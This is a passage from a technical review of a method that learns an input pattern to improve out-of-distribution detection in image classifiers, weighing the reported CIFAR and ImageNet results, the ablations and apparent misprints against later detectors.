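The evidence that noise helps the energy detectors is weak. On CIFAR-10, the best noise level lowers average FPR95 by 3.5 points compared with no noise, but three of the ten levels raise it, and its standard deviation over five training runs was 1.9 points. On CIFAR-100, training without noise gave the best result of the eleven settings, although its lead of 0.6 points over σ₁ = 1.0 is well within run-to-run variation. The energy detectors' AUROC also improves little, rising by less than half a point at the best noise levels, compared with 1.6 and 5.3 points for the softmax detectors.

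Zero noise is not the same as dropping the noise term. With σ₁ = 0, the loss still demands a low score on the bare pattern, while β = 0 removes that demand altogether. For the softmax score, the demand on the bare pattern is worth almost nothing:

| Training set and score | No noise term (β = 0) | Bare pattern only (σ₁ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 49.91 | 48.71 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 33.31 | 27.97 |
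| CIFAR-100, softmax | 83.25 | 83.07 |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 93.23 (possibly 83.23) | 75.01 |

Nearly all the benefit of the noise term comes from the noise itself for the softmax detectors, while most of it comes from the pattern alone for the energy detectors.

The two loss functions may explain this difference. The softmax noise loss reaches its minimum when all the logits are equal. For CIFAR-10, this imposes nine conditions on a pattern with 3,072 entries, so the pattern can probably meet them at one point without much effect elsewhere. The term then has no gradient, so it no longer influences training. The energy noise loss has no such minimum. It keeps falling as the logits fall, so it can keep pushing down their general level, which is more likely to carry over to other inputs.

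Wang and colleagues warn that extreme noise, such as σ₁ = 2, may overwhelm the pattern. The softmax results on CIFAR-100 fit this warning, since nearly all of the gain disappears at σ₁ = 2. On CIFAR-10, however, the softmax detector does about as well at σ₁ = 2 as it does on average across the non-zero noise levels.

### The effect of the SAM radius

The corresponding sweep over the SAM radius ρ gave these average FPR95 values, with the noise kept at its best level:

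| Training set and score | ρ = 0 | Best non-zero radius | ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 43.04 | 39.12 (ρ = 1) | 60.02 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 25.38 | 24.38 (ρ = 0.7) | 44.20 |
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 79.14 | 75.43 (ρ = 0.2) | 84.19 |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 76.49 | 75.18 (ρ = 0.05) | 77.39 |

The best radius beats training without SAM by 1.0 to 3.9 points, but it is again the best of ten attempts. Averaged over the eight radii from 0.02 to 1, SAM improves the CIFAR-10 softmax result by only one point and makes the CIFAR-10 energy result 1.4 points worse. The most consistent gain is for the CIFAR-100 softmax detector, where every radius except 5 lowers FPR95, but AUROC doesn't confirm it. The printed AUROC at ρ = 0 is 79.14%, identical to the FPR95, so one of the two may be a copying error.

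With a large radius of ρ = 5, both CIFAR-10 detectors perform worse than with no pattern (55.70% for softmax and 37.67% for energy). Wang and colleagues suggest that requiring a low loss over such a wide neighbourhood uses up too much of the pattern's capacity. SAM's treatment of the loss as linear may also contribute, since this is less plausible over a distance of 5 than over a distance of 1. Noise with σ₁ = 2 has a much greater length, about 111, but it typically moves the input by only 2 along the gradient, so it is less surprising that it does less harm.

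SAM does not replace noise in training the softmax detectors. The CIFAR-10 pattern trained with SAM at a radius of 1 but without noise reached only 48.71%.

### Noise as a stand-in for photographs

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, whereas those in a noise array are independent. The noise therefore contains very little of the broad variation in light and colour that accounts for much of the difference between photographs. For example, a picture in which every pixel is 0.5 brighter than average lies 0.5 × √3072 = 27.7 away from an average picture in the direction of uniform brightness. Noise with σ₁ = 0.4 typically moves only 0.4 in that direction, because its bright and dark pixels mostly cancel out.

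Noise should therefore help less when the OOD images are ordinary photographs of objects. Wang and colleagues repeated the softmax sweep with tiny-ImageNet, a near-OOD set for CIFAR-10, as the validation data, so their results can be used to check this.

| Noise level σ₁ | CIFAR-10, five usual OOD sets | CIFAR-10, tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.71 | 62.05 |
| 0.2 | 43.88 | 62.50 |
| 0.4 | 38.66 | 60.55 |
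| 1.0 | 42.76 | 67.30 |
| 2.0 | 42.11 | 71.85 |

On tiny-ImageNet, only σ₁ = 0.4 gave a lower FPR95 than no noise, and only slightly. All eight levels from 0.6 upwards raised it by about four points or more. For the CIFAR-100 softmax detector, the best level beat zero noise by just over a point. Wang and colleagues conclude from these sweeps that the best settings are similar whichever validation data they use. On CIFAR-10, the best σ₁ is indeed 0.4 with both validation sets, but the benefit of noise differs greatly between them.

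With strong noise, a user might therefore improve the detection of house numbers and textures while making the detection of unfamiliar objects worse.

### Real images instead of noise

Wang and colleagues tested whether real photographs would train a better pattern than noise, which is a crude substitute for them. They replaced each noise array in the loss with a random image from tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 barely changed for the softmax score and got slightly worse for the energy score, but individual results changed a lot in both directions.

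| OOD test set | Softmax, noise | Softmax, real images | Energy, noise | Energy, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 43.60 | 22.80 | 16.30 | 23.65 |
| LSUN | 40.70 | 22.40 | 16.85 | 23.15 |
| Places365 | 60.75 | 61.95 | 36.25 | 36.15 |
| Textures | 42.00 | 41.45 | 32.60 | 31.20 |
| SVHN | 27.25 | 67.15 | 16.45 | 13.80 |
| Average | 42.86 | 43.15 | 23.69 | 25.59 |

With the softmax score, real images roughly halved FPR95 on the scene photographs of iSUN and LSUN, but raised it from 27.25% to 67.15% on the house numbers of SVHN. That is worse than the 49.10% without a pattern.

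On CIFAR-100, real images did better than noise. In the softmax comparison, they lowered the average FPR95 by about 3.7 points, from 79.8% to 76.1%, and gave lower values on every set except SVHN, where the two were practically equal. These averages are calculated from the five results the table lists for each method. The table's printed averages, 76.54% for noise and 76.20% for real images, differ by only 0.3 points, but the noise average does not match the individual results. With the energy score, real images lowered the average from 77.08% to 75.68%, a difference close to run-to-run variation.

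Wang and colleagues conclude that training with real OOD images doesn't help much and can do harm. They conjecture that the OOD images used in training differ from those in the test and so bias the pattern in the wrong direction. This fits the CIFAR-10 softmax results, because tiny-ImageNet photographs resemble pictures of scenes more than pictures of house numbers.

With the energy score on the same training set, real images improved detection of SVHN and worsened detection of iSUN and LSUN, the reverse of their effect with the softmax score. The mismatch between tiny-ImageNet and the test sets is the same for both scores, so it can't be the whole explanation. Noise is also much further from any of the test sets than tiny-ImageNet is.

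Wang and colleagues also used tiny-ImageNet to retrain the weights of a CIFAR-10 network by outlier exposure. Without a pattern, the retrained network had an average FPR95 of 20.96%. Its FPR95 on SVHN was 35.85%, compared with 49.10% for the ordinary network. The same images that made the softmax pattern perform badly on SVHN improved the network's performance there, so tiny-ImageNet is not misleading in itself. A more likely problem is that a single fixed pattern has too little capacity to exploit varied photographs, so it lowers the scores of some kinds of image but does worse on others.

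Overlapping classes may have contributed too. If the tiny-ImageNet pictures that belong to CIFAR-10 classes stayed in the training data, minimizing the loss required, for example, high scores on dogs from CIFAR-10 but low scores on dogs from tiny-ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues had more success on near-OOD data with outliers made from the ID images. They rotated each training image by 90 degrees, or cut it into equal pieces and shuffled them, and added a third loss term that penalized high scores on the resulting images. With CIFAR-100 as OOD data for a CIFAR-10 classifier, training with rotated images as well as noise lowered FPR95 from 88.25% to 81.50% for the softmax score and from 49.75% to 47.85% for the energy score.

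The rotated images hardly changed the CIFAR-10 detectors' averages on the five usual sets, but they raised the CIFAR-100 energy detector's average from 75.95% to 79.71%. As with the tiny-ImageNet photographs, outliers that help detect one kind of unfamiliar image can make another kind harder to detect.

### Artificial outliers in later work

Most other detectors also have at least one parameter to tune, so they too need a substitute when OOD data is missing. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested Gaussian noise images as that substitute. For five post-hoc detectors that rescale or compare a network's internal features, they chose the parameters that best separated ID images from noise.

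Their noise had a standard deviation of 32, 64 or 128 on the 0-to-255 scale, or very roughly 0.5, 1 or 2 in normalised units, which is similar to the noise in the experiments with learned patterns. They compared it with outliers from held-out classes. To use these outliers, they retrained the network without some of its classes, tuned the detector to flag images from the missing classes, and then applied it to the original network. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over six OOD sets.

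| Detector (parameters to tune) | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, held-out classes | CIFAR-100, noise | CIFAR-100, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN (1) | 92.0 | 92.0 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| ASH (1) | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
| ReAct (1) | 89.3 | 89.8 | 76.8 | 80.7 |
| VRA (3) | 74.5 | 89.8 | 68.7 | 80.8 |
| PLF (7) | 86.0 | 89.3 | 67.6 | 80.9 |

Noise is usually good enough for detectors with one parameter but works much worse for those with several. Mondal and colleagues suggest that the more flexible detectors overfit to the noise, learning to separate it from ID images in a way that fails on real OOD images.

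The number of adjustable parameters can't be the only factor in this problem. VRA lost more than PLF on CIFAR-10, and learned patterns, which have thousands of adjustable entries, still improve detection on real photographs when trained on noise. The content of the test images also matters. For an ImageNet classifier, tuning VRA on noise instead of held-out classes raised AUROC on Textures from 92.8% to 96.0% but lowered it from 79.9% to 71.2% on NINCO, which the benchmark counts as near-OOD. The softmax patterns had a similar weakness on tiny-ImageNet.

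It would be interesting to replace the noise in pattern training with images from held-out classes, since these are real photographs already in the training set. However, this requires a network that never saw those classes. Mondal and colleagues could transfer a handful of tuned numbers from the retrained networks to the original one, but a pattern of 3,072 entries fitted to one network's weights may well fail on another's.

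Other recent methods generate outliers and train the classifier's weights on them. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes one such method, VOS.

 

For each class, VOS fits a Gaussian distribution to the network's internal features and draws outliers from its low-probability region. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* explains that these outliers lie near the class boundary and should make the boundary between ID and OOD data more compact. Pixel noise, by contrast, gives no control over where the resulting features end up.

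However, VOS can't directly replace noise in training a pattern, because the training needs outliers that are images. VOS's outliers are feature vectors that never pass through the input, so changing the pattern doesn't change their scores, and their loss has no gradient with respect to w.

Researchers also disagree about where artificial outliers should lie. *ARES* (2025) argues that using ID data to imitate outliers limits their quality, and generates them farther from the ID region instead of near its boundary. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) says that sampling diverse and representative outliers remains a key challenge. Independent pixel noise is neither very diverse nor very representative, since its arrays all have nearly the same length and the same grainy texture.

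Noise may be more useful when the weights can change. *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (Cheon and Paik, 2024) trained networks on random noise before any real data and found that this brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2026) instead trains a separate model to estimate the uncertainty of an already trained classifier, and reports better OOD detection with no loss of performance on ID data. A learned pattern also works on an already trained classifier, but a second model has far more capacity to learn from noise than one fixed array added to the input.

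## How much detection improves

Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-40-2 network on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and learned a separate pattern for each combination of network and score. They measured how well each score separated ID images from five OOD sets, with and without the pattern added to every image. The pattern lowered average FPR95 by 3 to 14 points in all six comparisons. The table gives averages over iSUN, Places365, Textures, SVHN and LSUN, in percent.

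| Training set and score | FPR95 without pattern | FPR95 with pattern | AUROC without pattern | AUROC with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 55.70 | 42.86 | 89.82 | 92.91 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 37.67 | 23.69 | 90.56 | 95.21 |
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 82.97 | 79.98 | 73.88 | 77.57 |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 81.61 | 77.07 | 76.50 | 79.93 |
| ImageNet, softmax | 54.93 | 40.50 | 88.57 | 91.22 |
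| ImageNet, energy | 52.73 | 43.23 | 86.14 | 89.10 |

On CIFAR-100, the patterned energy detector still accepts 771 of every 1,000 OOD images, which is too many for most uses. All the patterned results are probably a little optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose their training settings using held-out images from the same five OOD sets.

The gains mostly held up when the experiments were repeated with five random seeds. The energy detector's average FPR95 fell from 37.94% to 24.78% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.33% to 74.58% on CIFAR-100. For the CIFAR-100 softmax detector, the five individual results with the pattern average 80.27%, a gain of 2.8 points. The printed average is 88.27%, which would mean the pattern made detection worse, but this is almost certainly a misprint. This gain is the least certain of the six, since results on a single OOD set typically varied by more than a point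 between seeds.

Some of the ImageNet averages don't quite match the individual results either. The mismatch matters most for the energy score's AUROC, where the five results without the pattern average 87.70%, not 86.14%. That makes the gain 1.6 points, about half of what the table shows.

Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on CIFAR-100 to its larger number of classes, which makes OOD detection harder. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average gains are much larger on ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100.

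### The spread behind the averages

Most of the improvement on ImageNet comes from two of the five OOD sets. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| OOD set | Softmax, no pattern | Softmax, pattern | Energy, no pattern | Energy, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 52.45 | 11.54 | 45.40 | 32.83 |
| LSUN | 54.62 | 11.84 | 46.47 | 33.75 |
| Textures | 67.18 | 61.20 | 68.77 | 67.75 |
| Places365 | 73.25 | 70.59 | 75.01 | 71.85 |
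| SVHN | 28.49 | 44.58 | 27.60 | 12.85 |

With the softmax score, the pattern helps the detector reject nearly all iSUN and LSUN images but makes it accept over 50% more house-number images. On the three sets other than iSUN and LSUN, the pattern raises average FPR95 from 56.3% to 58.8%, so someone who tested on only those three would conclude that it makes detection slightly worse.

The bad result on SVHN held across five seeds. FPR95 averaged 28.69% without the pattern and 44.81% with it, and the standard deviations were about two points or less. The energy pattern instead more than halves FPR95 on the same images. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this reversal.

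It is also unclear why detection improves so much on iSUN and LSUN. Both contain photographs of scenes, but so does Places365, where the gain is only about three points. The difference may come from how the images were prepared. Many OOD experiments use copies of iSUN and LSUN that are only 32 pixels wide, which look blurred when enlarged for an ImageNet network. A pattern could then help detect the blur rather than the unfamiliar content. This is only a guess, because Wang and colleagues do not say which copies they used for ImageNet.

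The pattern also helps little with Places365 on the smaller datasets. Across the six combinations of training set and score, it lowers FPR95 on Places365 by at most 5.2 points, and for the CIFAR-100 softmax detector it raises FPR95 from 82.20% to 83.25%. That increase is too small to mean much. Every FPR95 in the main CIFAR results is a multiple of 0.05 points, which suggests that each OOD set had 2,000 images. With so few, the choice of test images alone would move a result near 50% by about a point.

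On CIFAR-10, the energy pattern helps more evenly across test sets. It lowers FPR95 by about 19 points on SVHN and Textures, 16 on iSUN, 11 on LSUN and 5 on Places365. This is the most convincing of the six results because it doesn't depend on one or two favourable sets.

### Convolutional networks and a vision transformer

Wang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with two other networks. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network like WRN-40-2, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to each other through attention. The table gives average FPR95 in percent.

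| Network | Softmax, no pattern | Softmax, pattern | Energy, no pattern | Energy, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 55.60 | 41.85 | 53.26 | 42.87 |
| WRN-40-2 | 54.93 | 40.50 | 52.73 | 43.23 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.95 | 31.63 | 21.64 | 20.61 |

The two convolutional networks gain about equally, and the transformer gains much less. With the energy score, the transformer improves by one point, which is less than the run-to-run variation of about two points in the WRN-40-2 results, so the pattern may have no effect in that case.

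Wang and colleagues argue that large models have less room for improvement because they already detect OOD images well. This explanation is not very convincing for the softmax score, because the transformer still accepts about a third of the OOD images. The CIFAR-10 energy detector started from a similar FPR95 (37.67%) and improved by 14 percentage points. The pattern removes about a quarter of the convolutional networks' softmax errors but less than a tenth of the transformer's.

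Unsuitable training settings are another possible explanation. The paper lists only one group of settings for ImageNet, and if they were tuned on WRN-40-2, they may not suit a transformer.

The choice of network matters far more here than the pattern. Without a pattern, the transformer's energy detector has an FPR95 of 21.64%, about half that of the best convolutional network with a pattern. The method is meant to avoid switching networks, but an operator who can switch would gain more from that than from adding a pattern.

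Comparisons between the networks need some caution, though. The paper also reports AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the mix of ID and OOD test images. With the softmax score and the pattern, the transformer has a higher AUROC than WRN-40-2 (92.52% against 91.22%) but a much lower AUPR (86.77% against 98.42%), which suggests that its test had a different mix. The mix shouldn't affect comparisons with and without the pattern on the same network.

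### Combinations with other detectors

The pattern can be combined with other ways of improving a detector, and Wang and colleagues tried four.

- MaxLogit uses the largest logit as the score without converting it into a probability.
- ReAct caps unusually high activations in the network's second-last layer before computing the logits.
- ODIN divides the logits by a large constant, here 1,000, and shifts each image slightly to raise its top class probability before scoring it.
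- Outlier exposure retrains the network on OOD pictures, again those of tiny-ImageNet.

For all four, they trained the pattern with the softmax losses. It lowered average FPR95 every time.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, no pattern | CIFAR-10, pattern | CIFAR-100, no pattern | CIFAR-100, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 38.90 | 29.56 | 79.87 | 75.37 |
| ReAct | 57.59 | 38.91 | 84.96 | 75.65 |
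| ODIN | 42.64 | 37.06 | 81.51 | 76.36 |
| Outlier exposure | 20.96 | 19.06 | 60.30 | 54.20 |

ReAct gains the most on CIFAR-10, almost 19 points, but it also had the worst result without the pattern, slightly worse than the plain softmax score. With the pattern, ReAct is still a little worse than the energy score without it (37.67%), and ODIN with the pattern is only just better than that.

On CIFAR-10, no combination that leaves the weights unchanged beats the patterned energy detector (23.69%). Patterned MaxLogit is almost six points behind it, although the two detectors do about equally well without a pattern. Their scores are usually close because the largest logit dominates the energy score. For the logits (8, 0, −1), the MaxLogit and energy scores are 8 and 8.0005. The energy losses probably train a better pattern than the softmax losses do, even though they match the score they are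 used with less closely. On CIFAR-100, the patterned MaxLogit, ReAct, ODIN and energy detectors are within two points of one another, which is too close to rank them.

Retraining on outliers improves detection more than adding the pattern does. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure without a pattern has a lower FPR95 than any patterned detector without such retraining, and adding the pattern to it lowers FPR95 by only another two points. The gain from adding it is larger on CIFAR-100 but uneven. FPR95 falls from 40.55% to 22.85% on iSUN but rises from 84.80% to 89.95% on SVHN. The pattern also makes the other detectors worse on some test sets. On CIFAR-10, for instance, it raises MaxLogit's FPR95 on Places365 from 43.70% to 50.60%.

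The ReAct results contain a misprint in the AUPR for CIFAR-10 against LSUN. The value with the pattern appears as 9.24%, next to an AUROC of 96.29%. The first digit is evidently missing, and the value should be about 99.24%. The error also affects the average AUPR, which the paper gives as 80.42% in the ReAct results and in its summary of all methods. With the corrected value, the average is 98.42%, so the pattern raises average AUPR by about one percentage point instead of lowering it by 17.

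### The Mahalanobis score

One older detector does much better on CIFAR-100 without any pattern. The Mahalanobis score uses the network's internal features φ(x) instead of its logits. It first computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class on the training images and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around these means. The distance of a new image from class c is then

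d(x, c) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

and the score is the negative of the smallest such distance. An image scores high if its features lie close to those of some class, after allowing for the directions in which features normally vary.

In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score has an average FPR95 of 55.63% on CIFAR-100. Without outlier exposure, the best detector using the pattern is MaxLogit, at 75.37%. Only the pattern combined with outlier exposure, at 54.20%, beats the Mahalanobis score, and this combination needs retraining and a collection of OOD images. The paper's claim that the pattern outperforms all other methods is therefore true on CIFAR-100 only for a network trained on outliers.

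The difference in AUROC is much smaller, with 82.26% for the Mahalanobis score and 81.85% for the patterned MaxLogit detector. On CIFAR-10, the patterned energy detector is clearly better than the Mahalanobis score, with an FPR95 of 23.69% against 34.18%.

Wang and colleagues say that a pattern could in principle improve distance-based scores too, but they left this out because steps such as computing the inverse covariance matrix make it hard to design a suitable loss. Combining a pattern with a distance-based score would have been the most interesting combination for CIFAR-100.

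However, the Mahalanobis score is probably not this good in general. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports that its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 63.83%, far below the softmax score's 78.55%. The tests used a ResNet-18 and a wider range of OOD sets, including near-OOD ones. *Decodable but Not Detectable* cites earlier evidence that the plain Mahalanobis score gets worse on near-OOD images.

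The version of the score also matters. One version combines several layers and uses OOD images to set each layer's weight. It reached 78.24% on CIFAR-100 in the test by Krumpl and colleagues, while a newer version, MDS++, reached 80.53%. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they used the multi-layer version. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier think the score fails because the raw features are arranged unfavourably, since normalising them removes much of the problem.

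### Near-OOD images

In their near-OOD test, Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as OOD data for the CIFAR-10 network. They tested the ordinary pattern and the patterns trained with shuffled or rotated images as well as noise. The table gives all the results in percent.

| Pattern | Softmax, FPR95 | Softmax, AUROC | Energy, FPR95 | Energy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.10 | 55.47 | 52.25 | 86.49 |
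| Trained with noise | 88.25 | 53.16 | 49.75 | 88.52 |
| Noise and shuffled images | 86.45 | 60.04 | 48.55 | 88.40 |
| Noise and rotated images | 81.50 | 65.69 | 47.85 | 88.90 |

With the energy score, each of the three patterns raises AUROC by about two points. With the softmax score, the ordinary pattern slightly lowers FPR95 but also lowers AUROC, to barely above chance, and only the patterns trained with shuffled or rotated images improve both measures.

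The softmax results are hard to believe. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the ordinary softmax score on the same two datasets and found an AUROC of 87.19%, compared with 55.47% here. They used a different architecture, ResNet-18, but that is unlikely to explain the 32-point gap, because the two papers report almost the same AUROC for the energy score (86.36% and 86.49%), which is calculated from the same logits as the softmax score.

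Other results from Wang and colleagues also contradict their softmax figures. In their tuning experiments, a patterned softmax detector for CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 86.81% on tiny-ImageNet, another near-OOD dataset. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the near-OOD experiment.

The FPR95 values differ just as much. Chen and colleagues report 53.08% for the softmax score, compared with 90.10% without the pattern and 81.50% with the best one. This comparison is less reliable than the AUROC comparison because Chen and colleagues follow the OpenOOD benchmark's protocol, which may treat OOD images as the positive class.

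The paper's largest near-OOD gain, an 8.6-point reduction in FPR95, is therefore measured against a baseline that is probably wrong. The energy results seem sound, but the gains are small, at most 4.4 points.

### Comparison with newer detectors

The two papers' energy results on near-OOD images agree closely, which allows a rough comparison between the learned pattern and detectors in current use. The table gives AUROC in percent for CIFAR-10 networks. The WRN-40-2 results come from Wang and colleagues and the ResNet-18 results from Chen and colleagues. KNN measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest training images. ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how much of an image's features lies outside the directions in which training features vary most.

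| Detector | Network | SVHN | Textures | Places365 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no pattern | WRN-40-2 | 90.91 | 85.43 | 89.65 | 86.49 |
| Energy, pattern | WRN-40-2 | 97.11 | 93.14 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Energy, no pattern | ResNet-18 | 91.79 | 89.47 | 89.25 | 86.36 |
| ViM | ResNet-18 | 94.50 | 95.15 | 89.49 | 87.75 |
| KNN | ResNet-18 | 92.67 | 93.16 | 91.77 | 89.73 |

The patterned energy detector still does well on CIFAR-10 in this table. It has the best result on SVHN, is level with KNN on Textures and Places365, and is about a point behind KNN on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues' method, which perturbs each image separately, is about as good as KNN overall. Differences of a point or two are not meaningful, because the networks differ and the pattern had the advantage of being tuned on the far-OOD sets.

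Results are less favourable for the scores that the pattern builds on. Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 existing post-hoc detectors (methods that work on a trained network without changing its weights) and their own detector, PRISM, on natural, medical and industrial images. The table gives average AUROC in percent for some of these detectors.

| Detector | Natural | Medical | Industrial | Average |
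|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 81.49 | 57.82 | 73.06 | 70.79 |
| Energy | 70.06 | 55.10 | 67.26 | 64.14 |
| KNN | 86.00 | 75.52 | 92.47 | 84.66 |
| MDS++ | 87.16 | 84.09 | 96.12 | 89.13 |
| PRISM | 90.36 | 94.86 | 96.56 | 93.92 |

The energy score has the third-lowest average. Its AUROC was 32.94% on one endoscopy task and 26.11% on one wheat task, meaning OOD images usually scored higher than familiar ones. A learned pattern might correct this, because its training raises the scores of familiar images, but Wang and colleagues tested it only on networks where the energy score already worked fairly well.

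PRISM joins features from early, middle and late layers into one long vector and does not use the logits. It finds the 512 directions in which these vectors vary most across the training images. The score combines the Mahalanobis distance within these directions with the size of the part of the vector outside them. Krumpl and colleagues report that this adds less than 1% to the running time when the network processes at least 16 images at once. Most of PRISM's lead comes from the medical images. On ImageNet it is nearly level with MDS++ (89.96% against 89.88%), and on the industrial images it is slightly worse than GRAM, an older detector that uses correlations between features at several layers.

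### Dependence on how the classifier was trained

A detector's rank can change completely depending on how the network was trained, even when the architecture and training images stay the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) applied 21 post-hoc detectors to 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. The kind of OOD data explained 34% of the variance in AUROC. The interaction between network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either explained alone, so a detector can do well on one network and badly on another.

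Average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to training methods such as MixUp and CutMix, which blend or splice training images. These methods narrow the range of the largest logits, so the scores of ID and OOD images overlap more. This would particularly affect the energy and MaxLogit scores.

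Detectors that rely on output confidence also tend to flag familiar images as unfamiliar when the network misclassifies them. The softmax score separated ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.72% when the ID images were correctly classified, but only 67.70% when they were misclassified. For GRAM, the two values were almost the same, at 89.67% and 89.66%. This difference could matter for a learned pattern, because it lowers the classifier's accuracy somewhat and so leaves more ID images misclassified.

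Such rankings can change from one test to another. SCALE, which rescales a network's activations, had the best average rank over the 56 networks. But in the cross-domain test by the same three researchers, which also used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, its AUROC was 69.02%, well below the softmax score's 77.94%.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier try to predict which detectors will suit a given network. They take eight measurements of its features on the training images, such as how tightly each class clusters around its mean, and use them to produce a shortlist of detectors without any OOD data. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional architecture and applied it to another. The performance gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available detector was 55 to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's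 benefit, since a user without OOD data would not know which detector on the shortlist is best.

Wang and colleagues used one fairly plain training method for each dataset, so their results don't show how well the pattern would work on networks with more elaborate training. The pattern might work better than a fixed rule because its training adapts it to the particular network. It might also work worse if the network's logits contain too little information about familiarity for any pattern to bring out.

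The newer comparisons do not answer this question because they omit the learned pattern. It is not among the 22 existing detectors in the cross-domain test or the 21 in the study of 56 networks, and it does not appear in the main tables of Chen and colleagues. There seems to be no independent replication, although a paper on another method may include the pattern as a baseline. All the published evidence that the pattern improves detection may therefore come from the group that proposed it.

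## Dependence on the dataset, the score and the tuning

A learned pattern would be easier to use if it worked for many classifiers. The one transfer experiment with published figures went badly. Wang and colleagues used the softmax pattern from CIFAR-10 for CIFAR-100. They report a rise in FPR95 from 42.86% to 94.79%, but the first figure is for CIFAR-10, where detection is easier. The fair comparison is with other results on CIFAR-100, in percent.

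| Pattern used on CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.97 | 73.88 |
| Learned on CIFAR-100 | 79.98 | 77.57 |
| Learned on CIFAR-10 | 94.79 | 57.62 |

The borrowed pattern is worse than no pattern by about 12 points on FPR95 and 16 points on AUROC. Accepting 95% of all images at random would give an FPR95 of 95%, so the softmax score with the borrowed pattern is practically useless at this threshold.

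The cause of the failure is unclear because the test changed the dataset and, presumably, the classifier at the same time. The CIFAR-100 network has different weights and a hundred outputs instead of ten. I can't say how much each change contributed, but the images seem the least likely cause, since both datasets consist of small photographs of objects in the same format. A simple experiment could separate the other two causes by swapping the patterns of two CIFAR-10 networks trained from different random starts. If the swapped patterns still work, the weights matter little and the change of classes caused the failure.

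If a pattern works only with the weights it was trained on, every update to the classifier requires a new pattern, and training one on CIFAR takes considerable compute. Each training step processes as many noise arrays as images, and SAM computes the gradient twice, so 50 passes through the training images require about as many gradient computations as 200 passes of ordinary training. Wang and colleagues trained the CIFAR classifiers themselves for 200 passes. Pattern training still takes somewhat less compute, because it needs no gradients for the weights. On ImageNet, pattern training is equivalent to 40 ordinary passes by the same count, compared with 120 for the classifier.

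### Using the pattern with another score

Changing the score does much less harm. Wang and colleagues combined each pattern with each score on the network and dataset the pattern came from. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC in percent.

| Score | Pattern learned with | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | No pattern | 55.70 / 89.82 | 82.97 / 73.88 |
| Softmax | Softmax losses | 42.86 / 92.91 | 79.98 / 77.57 |
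| Softmax | Energy losses | 40.19 / 94.83 | 77.07 / 76.27 |
| Energy | No pattern | 37.67 / 90.56 | 81.61 / 76.50 |
| Energy | Energy losses | 23.69 / 95.21 | 77.07 / 79.93 |
| Energy | Softmax losses | 28.22 / 94.70 | 78.48 / 79.24 |

On CIFAR-10, the softmax score works better with the energy pattern than with the softmax pattern. The energy score's FPR95 is 4.5 points higher with the softmax pattern than with the energy pattern, but still far lower than with no pattern.

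On CIFAR-100, the energy pattern has the same FPR95, 77.07%, with both scores, which may be a copying error. With the softmax score, its AUROC is slightly worse than the softmax pattern's. Wang and colleagues conclude that the energy losses suit both scores. The CIFAR-10 results support this much better than the CIFAR-100 results do.

The losses suggest why the energy pattern carries over better. The energy noise loss falls mainly when the largest logit on a noise input falls, which usually lowers the softmax score too. For example, changing the logits from (6, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0) lowers the softmax score from 0.995 to 0.787. The softmax noise loss only requires the logits to be equal, and a pattern can achieve that by raising the low ones. Changing the logits from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 2) minimises the softmax noise loss but raises the energy score from 2.24 to 3.10, when it should fall for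 a noise input. Wang and colleagues do not report the logits, so it is unknown whether this happens in their networks.

MaxLogit does worse than the energy score on CIFAR-10 mostly because the patterns were trained with different losses. With a softmax-trained pattern, the energy score reaches 28.22%, close to MaxLogit's 29.56% with the same kind of pattern.

The energy score also has a temperature T, which divides the logits before the exponential. Of the seven values tried with the energy pattern, the usual T = 1 gave the lowest FPR95 on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 rose from 74.1% at T = 1 to 89.3% at T = 1,000.

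### Using only part of the pattern

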